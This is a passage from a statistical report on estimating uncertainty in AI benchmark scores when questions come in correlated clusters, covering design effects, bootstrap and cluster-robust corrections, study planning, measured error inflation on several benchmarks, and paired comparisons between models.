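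In all these tests, however, d came from the same distribution as the prior. That distribution makes strong clustering very likely, with an average ICC of 0.6 and only 2% of simulated benchmarks below 0.2. This suits GSM-Symbolic, where Qiu estimated an ICC of 0.74 between variants of a template. But for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu's estimate is only 0.037, which corresponds to d = 26. Under the prior, the probability of a value that high is about five in a trillion.

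Even 10,000 draws from this prior will rarely include a d above 12, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.08. The method would therefore overestimate the correlation among SWE-bench tasks. With 20 tasks per repository, the interval would be at least about 20% too wide. This is a safer error than an interval that is too narrow, but a prior that allows weak clustering, such as a uniform prior on the ICC, would avoid it.

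### Bootstraps and adjusted intervals

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for this kind of clustered data. Anglin has since tested several, some based on formulas that survey statisticians published in 1998. Anglin studied text classifiers, using data in which each person wrote several texts. The people correspond to passages in a benchmark, and their texts correspond to questions.

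Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each. Each person's rate of correct classifications came from a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives an ICC of about 0.11. Anglin then drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of people.

With 30 texts per person, an interval that ignored the clustering contained the true value of 90% only about 65% of the time. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.11, or about 4.2, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 2.05 and the predicted coverage is 66%. With three texts per person, the predicted coverage is 92%, and Anglin found the same coverage for a bootstrap that ignored the clustering.

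Two kinds of bootstrap account for clusters. The cluster bootstrap draws people at random with replacement, keeps all their texts and computes the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the central 95% of the scores form the interval. The hierarchical bootstrap also draws people this way, but then redraws the texts within each person.

If the sample contains no errors, neither bootstrap can produce any, so the interval has zero width. Anglin's regularised versions therefore add an imaginary person with one right and one wrong answer, called pseudo-counts, before resampling.

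Anglin also adjusted the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the naive formula. The adjusted version replaces the number of texts with the effective sample size multiplied by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier from the t distribution. This factor allows for the small number of clusters.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 20 people with 30 texts each, the score is 90%, and the ICC is 0.11. The 600 texts have an effective sample size of 143, which the correction for 20 clusters reduces to 126. The adjusted interval runs from 83.3% to 94.2%, compared with 87.6% to 92.4% for the naive one.

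The table gives Anglin's results for 20 people with about 30 texts each.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Regularised cluster bootstrap | 91.7% |
| Agresti–Coull with effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull with effective sample size and t correction | 94.7% |
| Regularised hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |

Without the imaginary person, the cluster bootstrap covered the true value less than 90% of the time for samples of fewer than 20 people.

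The hierarchical bootstrap seems to do well here because two errors roughly cancel. The differences between people's average scores already reflect chance in which texts each person contributed, and redrawing the texts counts this variation again. With 30 texts per person, the double counting widens the interval by about 10%, which happens to be the correction needed with 20 clusters. With three texts per person, it makes the interval about 22% too wide, and adding more people would not fix this. Anglin found coverage above 95% throughout in that case.

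The adjusted Agresti–Coull interval does not depend on such a coincidence, so it seems the better default for a benchmark score. Anglin also recommends it when there are many texts per person, and reserves the hierarchical bootstrap for measures with no simple formula. However, these simulations used only one accuracy and one ICC.

Anglin also drew 1,200 texts directly from the whole population instead of choosing people first. Intervals that ignored the clustering then had about 95% coverage. This is consistent with Abadie and colleagues' argument that the need to adjust for clustering depends on how the data were sampled.

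### Corrections to the clustered standard error

Anglin's adjustment requires an estimate of the ICC. An analyst can instead correct the clustered standard error directly, without assuming anything about the correlation within clusters. The simplest correction, CR1, multiplies the variance by k/(k − 1).

When clusters differ in size, a large one needs more correction than a small one, because it pulls the observed score towards itself and so appears less unusual than it is. Bell and McCaffrey proposed a correction that allows for this in 2002, now called CR2. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) extended it to a wider range of regressions. For a benchmark score, applying CR2 means dividing each cluster's square in the clustered formula by 1 − s, where s is the cluster's share of all items.

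The correction barely changes the contribution of a cluster with 2% of the items, but doubles that of a cluster with half of them. If all clusters are the same size, CR2 and CR1 are identical. If the items are independent, this form of CR2 gives a variance estimate that is exactly right on average. Pustejovsky and Tipton report that CR2 also removes much of the bias when a working assumption like this is wrong. The analyst combines CR2 with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the cluster sizes and can be far fewer than k − 1.

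Another version, CR3, divides by (1 − s)² instead. It closely approximates the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. Pustejovsky and Tipton think CR3 tends to overcorrect. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, favour it because its tests were usually the most reliable in simulations, though sometimes too cautious. The choice hardly matters unless a few clusters contain a large share of the items.

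MacKinnon and colleagues reject the common rule that 50 clusters are enough. They think 20 can be enough if the clusters are similar, while 200 can be too few if they are not. In one simulation they describe, half of the observations belonged to a single cluster. With 201 clusters, tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it almost 50% of the time, so the matching 95% confidence intervals would miss the true value about half the time. MacKinnon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the median and maximum cluster size as well as the number of clusters.

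The remedy they recommend most often is the wild cluster bootstrap, which tests one possible value of the true accuracy at a time. To test whether the accuracy could be 60%, for example, the computer does the following:

1. Subtract 0.6 from every item's score and add up the results within each cluster.
2. Add up the cluster totals and divide by their standard error to get a test statistic.
3. Keep or reverse the sign of each cluster's total, with equal probability, and recompute the statistic.
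4. Repeat step 3 thousands of times, and reject 60% if the original statistic is more extreme than 95% of the new ones.

The confidence interval contains every accuracy that the test does not reject. Every repetition uses the same clusters with the same sizes, while the cluster bootstrap can pick a very large cluster several times or not at all. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) studied bootstrap tests for data with 5 to 30 clusters in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*. Their methods could reduce the rate of false rejections from 10% to the intended 5%.

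With very few clusters, there are too few ways to reverse the signs. Five clusters allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Reversing every sign always gives a statistic as extreme as the original, so if ties count, the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 6%, and the 95% interval cannot exclude any value. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a variant by Webb that multiplies each total by one of six values instead of two, which gives 7,776 combinations for five clusters.

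Reversing the signs also assumes that results are distributed symmetrically around the tested accuracy. This is doubtful for a model with 95% accuracy, because it can do much worse than average on a passage but not much better.

### Planning by number of sources

A more reliable solution is to include more clusters in the first place. To see how much this helps, write the score on an item as the true accuracy, plus a shift shared by its whole cluster, plus a remainder specific to the item. Let B be the variance of the shifts between clusters and W the variance of the remainders within clusters. The benchmark score averages k independent shifts, which contribute a variance of B/k. It also averages n independent remainders, which contribute W/n. For clusters of equal size,

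variance of the score = B/k + W/n

This is the design-effect formula in another form, since B = ρv and W = (1 − ρ)v, where v is the variance of one item's score. Adding questions to each cluster reduces only the second term, while adding clusters reduces both.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 passages with ten questions each, the model's accuracy is 70% and ρ is 0.2. Then B is 0.042 and W is 0.168. The table compares several ways to change the benchmark.

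| Design | Passages | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 20 | 200 | 5.4 points |
| Ten more questions on each passage | 20 | 400 | 5.0 points |
| Unlimited questions on the same passages | 20 | – | 4.6 points |
| Ten new passages with ten questions each | 30 | 300 | 4.4 points |
| Twenty new passages with ten questions each | 40 | 400 | 3.8 points |
| One question on each of 200 passages | 200 | 200 | 3.2 points |

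Adding ten new passages with 100 questions helps more than adding any number of questions on the old passages. Anglin gives a similar example with 400 texts, 90% accuracy and an ICC of 0.1. The 95% interval is ±4.3 points with ten texts per person and ±9.3 points with 50.

New passages usually cost more than new questions, so one question per passage is not always the best use of a budget. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

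best number of questions per passage = √[(cost of a passage / cost of a question) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a passage costs 20 times as much as a question, the best number of questions per passage is about nine when ρ = 0.2, three when ρ = 0.74, and 23 when ρ = 0.037.

Qiu tested this kind of planning on real evaluation results. The GSM-Symbolic data contained 20 variants of each of 250 templates, which were derived from 100 original mathematics questions. The small mathematics model answered each variant 64 times. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the published results of 129 submissions, each from an AI system that had attempted all 500 tasks.

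Qiu estimated the variances from a pilot portion of the data, used them to predict how the standard deviation of the score would change if the same number of problems came from fewer sources, and checked the prediction against the rest of the data. Qiu's formula also allows for small pools of sources by multiplying the between-source term by 1 − k/K, where K is the number of sources available.

The table gives the standard deviation relative to a baseline, which was 100 problems from 100 templates for GSM-Symbolic and 40 randomly drawn tasks for SWE-bench. The last column shows the coverage of a cluster bootstrap that used only the evaluated problems.

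| Design | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 50 templates × 2 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic, 20 templates × 5 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates × 10 | 3.49 | 3.52 | 85% |
| SWE-bench, 8 repositories × 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 91% |
| SWE-bench, 4 repositories × 10 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 82% |
| SWE-bench, 2 repositories × 20 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 53% |
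| SWE-bench, 1 repository × 40 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0% |

The predictions were close except for a single repository. Using few repositories increases the standard deviation much less than using few templates, because tasks from the same repository are only weakly related. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much precision as 26 random tasks. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by three to four points, a shift that error bars would not show.

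The cluster bootstrap failed when there were few sources to resample. With ten templates, each of the three difficulty levels had only three or four templates. Naive intervals did even worse in that case, with 51% coverage. With one repository, every bootstrap resample was identical, so the interval had zero width.

Qiu instead took the ICC from the pilot and multiplied the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. This gave 93–98% coverage on GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. It works because the pilot provides an estimate of how much sources differ, which can't be obtained from a benchmark with one source.

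Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. In the GSM-Symbolic tests, a pilot based on six original questions gave predictions for the ten-template design that ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. With 15 questions, the range was 11% too low to 16% too high, and using 24 hardly improved it. A pilot can also miss weak clustering. In an early version of its simulation, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* fitted a mixed model to weakly clustered answers and estimated the cluster variance as zero.

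For SWE-bench, the published results of three earlier submissions were enough to predict the ratio for two repositories to within about 13%. Reusing these results required no new answers, whereas the GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation. Qiu concludes that a new pilot is worthwhile only if many later evaluations use its estimates.

An ICC estimated from other systems may also be wrong for a new one. Most ICCs across the SWE-bench submissions were between 0.007 and 0.073, which imply design effects of 1.1 and 2.4 with 20 tasks per repository. Once the new system has been tested, the evaluator can estimate the ICC from its results if the benchmark has enough sources.

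The correction was less successful for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. On GSM-Symbolic, coverage with the correction was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Qiu suspects that the pilot was too small to estimate this measure's ICC, which varied widely between pilots, but could not rule out other causes.

Qiu also grouped the problems of MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty. The formula predicted the extra variation fairly well when each simulated benchmark contained only 12 of the 35 groups. In other simulations, every benchmark had the same mix of groups, which made the groups strata, like the subjects of MMLU. Naive intervals then had 99% coverage and needed no widening, despite the high ICC in the pilot data.

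## Measured error inflation on benchmarks with known groups

Some benchmarks record which questions belong together, so an analyst with a model's answers can compare the naive and clustered standard errors. In published results, the clustered standard error is between 1.0 and about 3 times the naive one.

### Passages and translated problems

Miller seems to have published the first figures in 2024, after testing Anthropic models on DROP, MGSM and RACE-H (reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese high-school students). The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H. Clustering therefore widened the 95% interval from ±0.9 to ±2.6 points on DROP, from ±1.7 to ±3.2 on MGSM and from ±0.9 to ±1.0 on RACE-H.

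Miller does not give ICCs, but we can work them out from the ratios. Squaring DROP's ratio gives a design effect of 9.3. DROP has 16.4 questions per passage on average, so 1 + 15.4ρ = 9.3 and ρ is about 0.54. The same calculation gives 0.28 for MGSM, which has ten versions of each problem, and 0.09 for RACE-H, which has 3.3 questions per passage.

This calculation assumes that all clusters are the same size. This holds for MGSM, but the number of questions varies between reading passages, and large clusters add more to the variance than small ones. The ICCs for DROP and RACE-H are therefore probably somewhat too high. For example, if the number of questions per DROP passage had a standard deviation of half its mean, DROP's ICC would be 0.43.

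The design effects change which benchmark looks most precise. RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP (3,498 versus 9,622), but its effective sample size is nearly three times as large (about 2,890 versus about 1,030).

RACE-H's ICC is low partly because the model did well on it. A naive standard error of 0.46 points on 3,498 questions implies an accuracy of about 92%, compared with about 76% on MGSM. Under the probit model, the same latent correlation produces a lower observed correlation when accuracy is high. The latent correlations are about 0.24 for RACE-H and 0.46 for MGSM, so they differ less than the ICCs do. A weaker model with 76% accuracy on RACE-H would have an ICC of about 0.14, but the ratio would rise only from 1.10 to 1.15 because the clusters are small.

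Miller gives one ratio per benchmark and does not name the models, so these figures don't show how much the inflation varies between models.

### Questions generated from maintenance rules

Benchmarks that generate many questions from a few sources can have much larger clusters. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) started from 118 rules that engineers wrote for equipment such as chillers and boilers. Each rule lists sensor readings that signal a fault and the repairs or checks a technician should consider. A program turned these rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions by varying the readings, the correct action and the wrong options. The cluster analysis covers the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, about 44 per rule.

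De Silva and colleagues report ICCs from 0.87 to 0.91 across 30 models, with a mean of 0.896. This implies a design effect of about 40, an effective sample size of about 130 and intervals about six times as wide as the naive ones. But they also calculated intervals directly from the differences between rules, and these averaged ±4.1 points, only 3.2 times as wide as the naive average of ±1.3.

The smaller figure seems to be right. On average, a model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 22 points across rules. For a model with 75% accuracy, an ICC of 0.896 would require a standard deviation of √(0.896 × 0.1875), or 41 points. The model would have to get nearly all the questions right on most rules and nearly all of them wrong on most of the others. But only 7.3% of rule-model combinations had an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. A standard deviation of 22 points across 118 rules gives a standard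 error of 2.0 points and an interval of ±4.0, which agrees with the direct calculation.

Working backwards from the ratio of 3.2 gives a design effect of about 10.5, an ICC of about 0.22 and an effective sample size of about 500. The reported 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average score, rather than the correlation between two questions. Averages over many questions are much more reliable than single answers. With an ICC of 0.2, an average over 44 questions has a reliability of

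44 × 0.2 / (1 + 43 × 0.2) = 0.92

Using this reliability in the design-effect formula counts the cluster size twice.

Even the ratio of 3.2 is approximate, because the direct intervals give every rule equal weight, while the naive ones give every question equal weight. This also changes the score, from 77.4% to 75.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In addition, the rules belong to 16 types of equipment. If a new version of the benchmark would cover the same types, they are strata, like the subject categories of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and the correct ratio would be somewhat lower.

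De Silva and colleagues conclude that the data do not distinguish the three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing two models' accuracy rule by rule tests this better than checking whether the intervals for their individual scores overlap, because all three models answered the same questions and a hard rule can lower all their scores together. This comparison gave a p-value of 0.51 for the top two models, and no pair among the four closest models differed significantly at the usual 0.05 threshold.

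The conclusion therefore does not depend on the exaggerated ICC. For the top two models, it does not depend on clustering either, since a test that treated all 5,180 questions as independent gave a p-value of 0.15. But the two models may not be equally good. If they are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered the most questions correctly, the rule-level test implies that the difference could be anywhere from 1.7 points in Gemini's favour to 3.4 in Claude's.

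De Silva and colleagues also think the uneven accuracy across rules is a sign that models recognise familiar types of rule instead of working through the conditions. The typical model had about ten times as many rules with at least 90% accuracy as chance would produce if all rules were equally hard. But differences in difficulty between rules would also produce an excess. A high ICC shows that a model tends to get questions from the same rule right or wrong together, but it doesn't identify the cause.

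### Small and null effects

Sometimes clustering makes almost no difference. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between pairs of AI models. For pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee compared the ordinary standard error with one that allows any correlation between votes on the same prompt. The median ratio of the two was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

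Clustering by prompt had no effect because Arena users write their own prompts, so two votes on the same pair of models rarely share a prompt. When each cluster contains one vote, the design effect is 1 whatever the ICC, so the result does not show that votes on the same prompt would be independent. It also does not cover correlation between votes by the same person, or between prompts that ask nearly the same thing in different words. Measuring correlation between such prompts would require inferring clusters from the text.

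Chatbot Arena has only one vote per prompt, so Lee could not separate differences between prompts from disagreement between voters. This also complicates Lee's finding that preferences appeared to vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena as in MT-Bench, a curated set of prompts. Lee estimated the variance within Arena prompts at 0.000, probably because there were no repeated votes rather than because voters agreed perfectly.

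The clusters in *JudgeSense* were larger, but the effect was still small. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 AI judges change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. For each item, they compared a judge's agreement across two wordings with its agreement when it saw the same wording twice. The difference between the two is the effect of rewording.

The 880 items came from far fewer sources. For example, the 250 items in the relevance task, where the judge picks the passage that better fits a query, covered 50 topics. The 250 items in the coherence task, where the judge rates summaries, came from 92 documents. Resampling sources instead of items widened no interval by more than 0.2 percentage points and changed none of the conclusions.

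However, the intervals were already narrow, so a small absolute change can be a larger relative one. The relevance interval was 1.6 points wide, from −4.6 to −3.0. An increase of 0.2 points would make it about 14% wider, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.08 with five items per topic. The correlation may be low because the score is the difference between a judge's consistency with the same wording and with different wordings. If a difficult topic lowers both, the subtraction removes much of that shared effect.

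Bellibatlu and colleagues had earlier identified each item's source from its name. This failed for two of the four tasks, so the intervals meant to be clustered by source for those tasks were clustered by item instead. The mistake would have been easy to miss, because weak clustering also leaves the interval unchanged. Their corrected script reads each item's recorded source and stops if it can't find one.

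Clustering mattered more when Bellibatlu and colleagues treated the judges as a sample. The 25 judges came from eight vendors, and one vendor supplied seven of them. Clustering by vendor multiplied the standard errors by 1.37 to 1.63. Only two of the four tasks then showed an effect clearly larger than two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. Vendor clustering measures uncertainty about how other judges would behave, whereas source clustering measures uncertainty about how these judges would behave on new items.

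*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a moderate effect in a benchmark for research ideas. Four models each wrote one proposal for each of 200 groups of related papers. An AI judge compared every pair of proposals within a group, which gave 1,200 comparisons. Resampling groups instead of individual comparisons made the intervals 11–27% wider.

The comparisons in this design are somewhat correlated, because each proposal appears in three of them and a weak one can lose all three. But the models were far enough apart that the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples. The two best models had estimated abilities of 1.26 and 0.74 on a log-odds scale, with intervals of about ±0.13. Even if the intervals were 27% wider, they wouldn't overlap.

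The judge compared each pair of proposals in both orders. Wang and colleagues combined the two verdicts into one result, because counting them as separate comparisons would have doubled the apparent sample size.

A sample can also have weaker clustering than the benchmark it comes from. *OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 6,077 questions about figures from 1,080 cell-biology papers, or 5.6 per paper. Three biologists answered a sample of 300 questions from 251 papers, or 1.2 per paper. The intervals for their scores, computed by resampling whole papers, are between 5% narrower and 6% wider than naive intervals. A large effect was impossible with so few questions per paper. On the full benchmark, an ICC of 0.1 would make the interval 21% wider.

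### Repeated answers to the same item

As with the LeetCode runs, repeated answers to the same item form a cluster and can be strongly correlated.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this for AI judges. They used VerifyBench, a set of reasoning questions, each with a reference answer, a candidate answer and a human label showing whether the two agree. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged 150 items from VerifyBench and 100 from a harder version. Each model rated every item ten times under each of three prompts, which gave 52,500 judgments.

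Zhang and Martinez calculated the ICC separately for correct and incorrect candidate answers. Otherwise, even a perfect judge would have a high ICC, because it always accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. On VerifyBench, the ICCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings of an item were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across both versions of the benchmark, standard errors calculated as if the ten ratings were independent were typically too small by a factor of 2.7.

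Extra ratings of the same item add very little information when the ICC (ρ) is this high, because the effective number of ratings per item cannot exceed 1/ρ. For Qwen3-8B under the standard prompt, the ICC was 0.71, so ten ratings were equivalent to 1.35 independent ones. Twenty would be equivalent to 1.38, and the limit is 1.41. Ten ratings of each of 150 items therefore give about as much information about the model's error rate as single ratings of 200 items.

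A majority vote does not solve the problem. In a simulation by Zhang and Martinez, a single rating classified 86% of items correctly. A majority vote over ten ratings raised this to 99.6% when the ratings were independent, but only to 88.5% when the ICC was 0.5. At an ICC of 0.9, the vote was no better than a single rating.

Wrongly assuming independence can also bias the estimates themselves. Some statistical models use how often a judge's repeated ratings agree to estimate its error rates without human labels. Zhang and Martinez tested one such model, which assumes that the ratings of an item are independent once its true label is known. The model's 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers excluded the value calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark version.

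This happens because a judge with a high ICC tends to give an item the same verdict all ten times, even when that verdict is wrong. A model that assumes independence treats such agreement as evidence of accuracy. In all 42 cases, it underestimated the total error rate, which is the sum of the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

Replacing the independence assumption with a beta-binomial model raised the coverage of intervals for the rate of wrong acceptances to 90% on VerifyBench. The correction is less reliable when ratings are very strongly correlated. In simulations with ten ratings per item and an ICC of 0.75, its intervals for the total error rate had 56% coverage. If nearly all the ratings of an item agree, the data contain little information about how often the judge is consistently wrong, so the evaluator needs human labels.

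METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has to deal with both related tasks and repeated attempts. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Similar tasks form a family, and a model usually attempts each task several times. METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap:

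1. Draw task families at random, with replacement.
2. Draw tasks within each selected family.
3. Draw attempts at each selected task.
4. Fit the curve that relates success to task length, and read off the time horizon.
5. Repeat many times and use the central 95% of the results as the interval.

As in Anglin's simulations, redrawing at the lower levels counts some chance variation more than once, which can make the interval too wide. For example, consider a simple average score over 50 families of four tasks, with five attempts at each task. If the variance is 0.05 between families, 0.10 between tasks in a family and 0.07 between attempts at a task, the interval will be about 13% too wide. The figure would differ for a time horizon, which is estimated from a fitted curve. This error is much smaller than the one from ignoring strong clustering, and it makes the interval more conservative.

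### Why the inflation varies so much

The table compares the results. An asterisk marks figures derived from the published ones.

| Benchmark | Cluster | Items per cluster | ICC | Design effect | Correct ÷ naive standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Passage | 16.4 | 0.54* | 9.3* | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Problem in ten languages | 10 | 0.28* | 3.5* | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3.3 | 0.09* | 1.2* | 1.10 |
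| DiagnosticIQ | Maintenance rule | 44 | 0.22* | 10.5* | 3.2 |
| VerifyBench | Repeated ratings of one item | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.3* | 2.4–3.1* |
| Research ideas | Group of papers | 6 comparisons | – | 1.2–1.6* | 1.11–1.27 |
| JudgeSense, relevance | Topic | 5 | Up to 0.08* | Up to 1.3* | Up to 1.14* |
| OmniVCBench, human sample | Paper | 1.2 | – | 0.9–1.1* | 0.95–1.06* |
| Chatbot Arena | Prompt | About 1 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |

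Cluster size and ICC contribute about equally to the difference in ratio between DROP and RACE-H. DROP's ratio would fall from 3.05 to about 1.5 if it had RACE-H's ICC and the same 16.4 questions per passage, or the same ICC and only 3.3 questions per passage. DiagnosticIQ has a lower ICC than MGSM but a much higher ratio, because it has over four times as many questions per cluster.

The ICC tends to be highest when little changes between items. Repeated ratings differ only through randomness in the judge's answers, and variants of a GSM-Symbolic template differ only in names and numbers. SWE-bench tasks from the same repository can involve quite different bugs, and Qiu's estimate of their ICC is only 0.037. But DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage, and their derived ICCs still differ by a factor of six, so it would be risky to borrow an ICC from another benchmark with the same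 type of cluster.

Even a low ICC can have a large effect on the standard error. SWE-bench Verified has about 42 tasks per repository on average, so an ICC of 0.037 makes the standard error at least 1.6 times the naive one if the repositories are a sample from a wider set. In a more extreme example from Lee, detecting a 55–45 preference between two models with 90% probability takes 1,051 independent votes. If every pair of votes had a correlation of just 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because the effective sample size could never exceed 1,000.

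Even when the ICC (ρ) is unknown, the correct standard error can be at most √m times the naive one if every cluster has m items, because the design effect is m when ρ is 1. This limit is about 1.8 for RACE-H and 4.0 for DROP, if each benchmark's questions are treated as evenly divided among its passages. The limit is 6.6 for DiagnosticIQ, so intervals six times as wide as the naive ones would have required nearly perfect correlation within every rule.

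## Comparing two models on the same grouped questions

People often use benchmark scores to compare two models. If both models answer the same items, the difference between their scores can be much more certain than either score, because a hard passage lowers both and most of its effect cancels out. Clustering still matters if one model's lead varies between passages.

### The paired standard error

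Write d for the difference between the two models' scores on an item. It is 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of d is the gap between the two benchmark scores, and its standard error is

paired standard error = √(variance of d / n)

An equivalent formula uses the standard error of each score and the correlation r between the two models' item scores:

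paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With r = 0, this is the formula for two models that answered separate sets of questions. If the two scores have equal standard errors, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by the fraction r. Miller gives an example with r = 0.5 and says the reduction is one third, but the formula gives one half. Correcting this also lowers Miller's estimate of how many independent questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, from about 969 to 727.

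Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of a single score, which implies a typical r of about 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% would need to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, but by only 8 points in a paired test.

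Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports 40 comparisons between small open-weight models on four benchmarks, in which an unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Some common calculators give the number of questions per model for an unpaired test. Multiplying that number by 1 − r overstates the reduction, because it gives only about half the questions a paired test needs. To distinguish accuracies of 65% and 60% with r = 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions, while the correct formula gives 1,028.

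### Adding clusters

The clustered version applies the earlier formula to the differences. Write D for the average of d:

clustered paired standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of [sum over the cluster's items of (d − D)]²)

Suppose a benchmark has 40 passages with ten questions each. Model B gets eight questions right on each of 20 easy passages and four on each of 20 hard ones, so it scores 60%. Compared with B, model A gets two more questions right on ten passages, one more on ten, the same number on ten and one fewer on ten. Each set of ten has five easy and five hard passages. A scores 65%.

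| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval, clustered by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 65% | ±7.1 points |
| Model B's score | 60% | ±6.2 points |
| Difference, ignoring the pairing | 5 points | ±9.4 points |
| Difference, paired | 5 points | ±3.5 points |

The intervals for the two scores overlap widely, but the paired interval for their difference excludes zero. The scores are uncertain mainly because another sample of passages could contain more hard ones, which would lower both scores.

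Ignoring the clusters can make a comparison look more certain than it is. In Miller's fictional example, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon by 2.7 points on MGSM, with a clustered paired standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference is not significant. With naive standard errors and the same correlation between the models, the paired standard error would have been about 1.0 points and the difference would have looked significant.

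### The ICC of the differences

The design effect for a comparison uses the ICC of the differences d, not the ICC of either model's scores:

ICC of the differences = variance of A's lead across clusters / variance of d

If A leads by the same amount in every cluster, the ICC of the score differences is zero, even if the clusters vary greatly in difficulty. Suppose A leads by 5 points on 1,000 items in 100 clusters of ten, and the two models' scores differ on 20% of the items. If the lead is the same in every cluster, the 95% interval for the difference is ±2.8 points. If A instead leads by 50 points on ten clusters and by nothing on the other 90, the ICC is 0.11, the design effect is 2.0 and the interval is ±3.9 points. The interval is wider because a new sample of clusters might contain more or fewer of the kind on which A does well.

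In the mixed model for several AI models, subtracting one model's log-odds from another's cancels the item difficulty (b_i) and cluster difficulty (u_c) but leaves the model-specific cluster effects (w_jc). These difficulties cancel less completely in percentage points. A lead of 0.5 in log-odds raises a success rate of 50% by 12 points but a rate of 95% by only 2, so a lead that is constant across clusters in log-odds can vary in points if some clusters are very easy.

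A mixed model without the w_jc terms assumes that one model's lead over another is even across subjects. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. With random effects only for subjects, the standard error of a difference between models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value. That version treated two models' answers to the same question as no more alike than their answers to two different questions in the same subject. Adding an effect for each question reduced the standard error to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from the paired formula. Neither version had a term for a model's particular strength in a subject, so neither could show whether a lead came from only a few subjects.

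Testing many pairs of models raises the chance of finding a false difference. In the same work's simulation of four equally good models, tests of all six pairs found at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

Averaging repeated answers makes a comparison more precise but also raises the ICC of the differences. Wang found that randomness in answers usually contributes more to the variance of d than differences between questions do, so averaging can help a lot, but Wang's analysis leaves out clustering. Suppose the variance of d is 0.20, of which 0.16 is randomness in answers and 0.01 comes from one model's lead varying across clusters. The ICC is 0.05 with one answer per item and rises to 0.25 once averaging has removed the randomness. Averaging would cut the standard error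 by 55% if the items were independent, but by only 33% with clusters of ten.

### Neighbours on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard

Kotawala estimated the ICC of the differences on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. The study compared the nine pairs of neighboring models in the top ten of a public leaderboard. The median ICC was 0.0010 and the median design effect was 1.88. Three pairs had much larger design effects of 31.5, 11.5 and 6.7.

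The table shows these three pairs and, for contrast, the top two models. The intervals and the spread of the lead are calculated from Kotawala's published counts and ICCs.

| Ranks | Gap in points | ICC of differences | Standard deviation of lead across subjects | 95% interval, independent items | 95% interval, clustered by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 0.0004 | 0.3 points | ±0.3 | ±0.4 |
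| 4 and 5 | 6.6 | 0.036 | 9.3 points | ±0.9 | ±4.9 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.9 | 0.0067 | 4.2 points | ±0.9 | ±2.4 |
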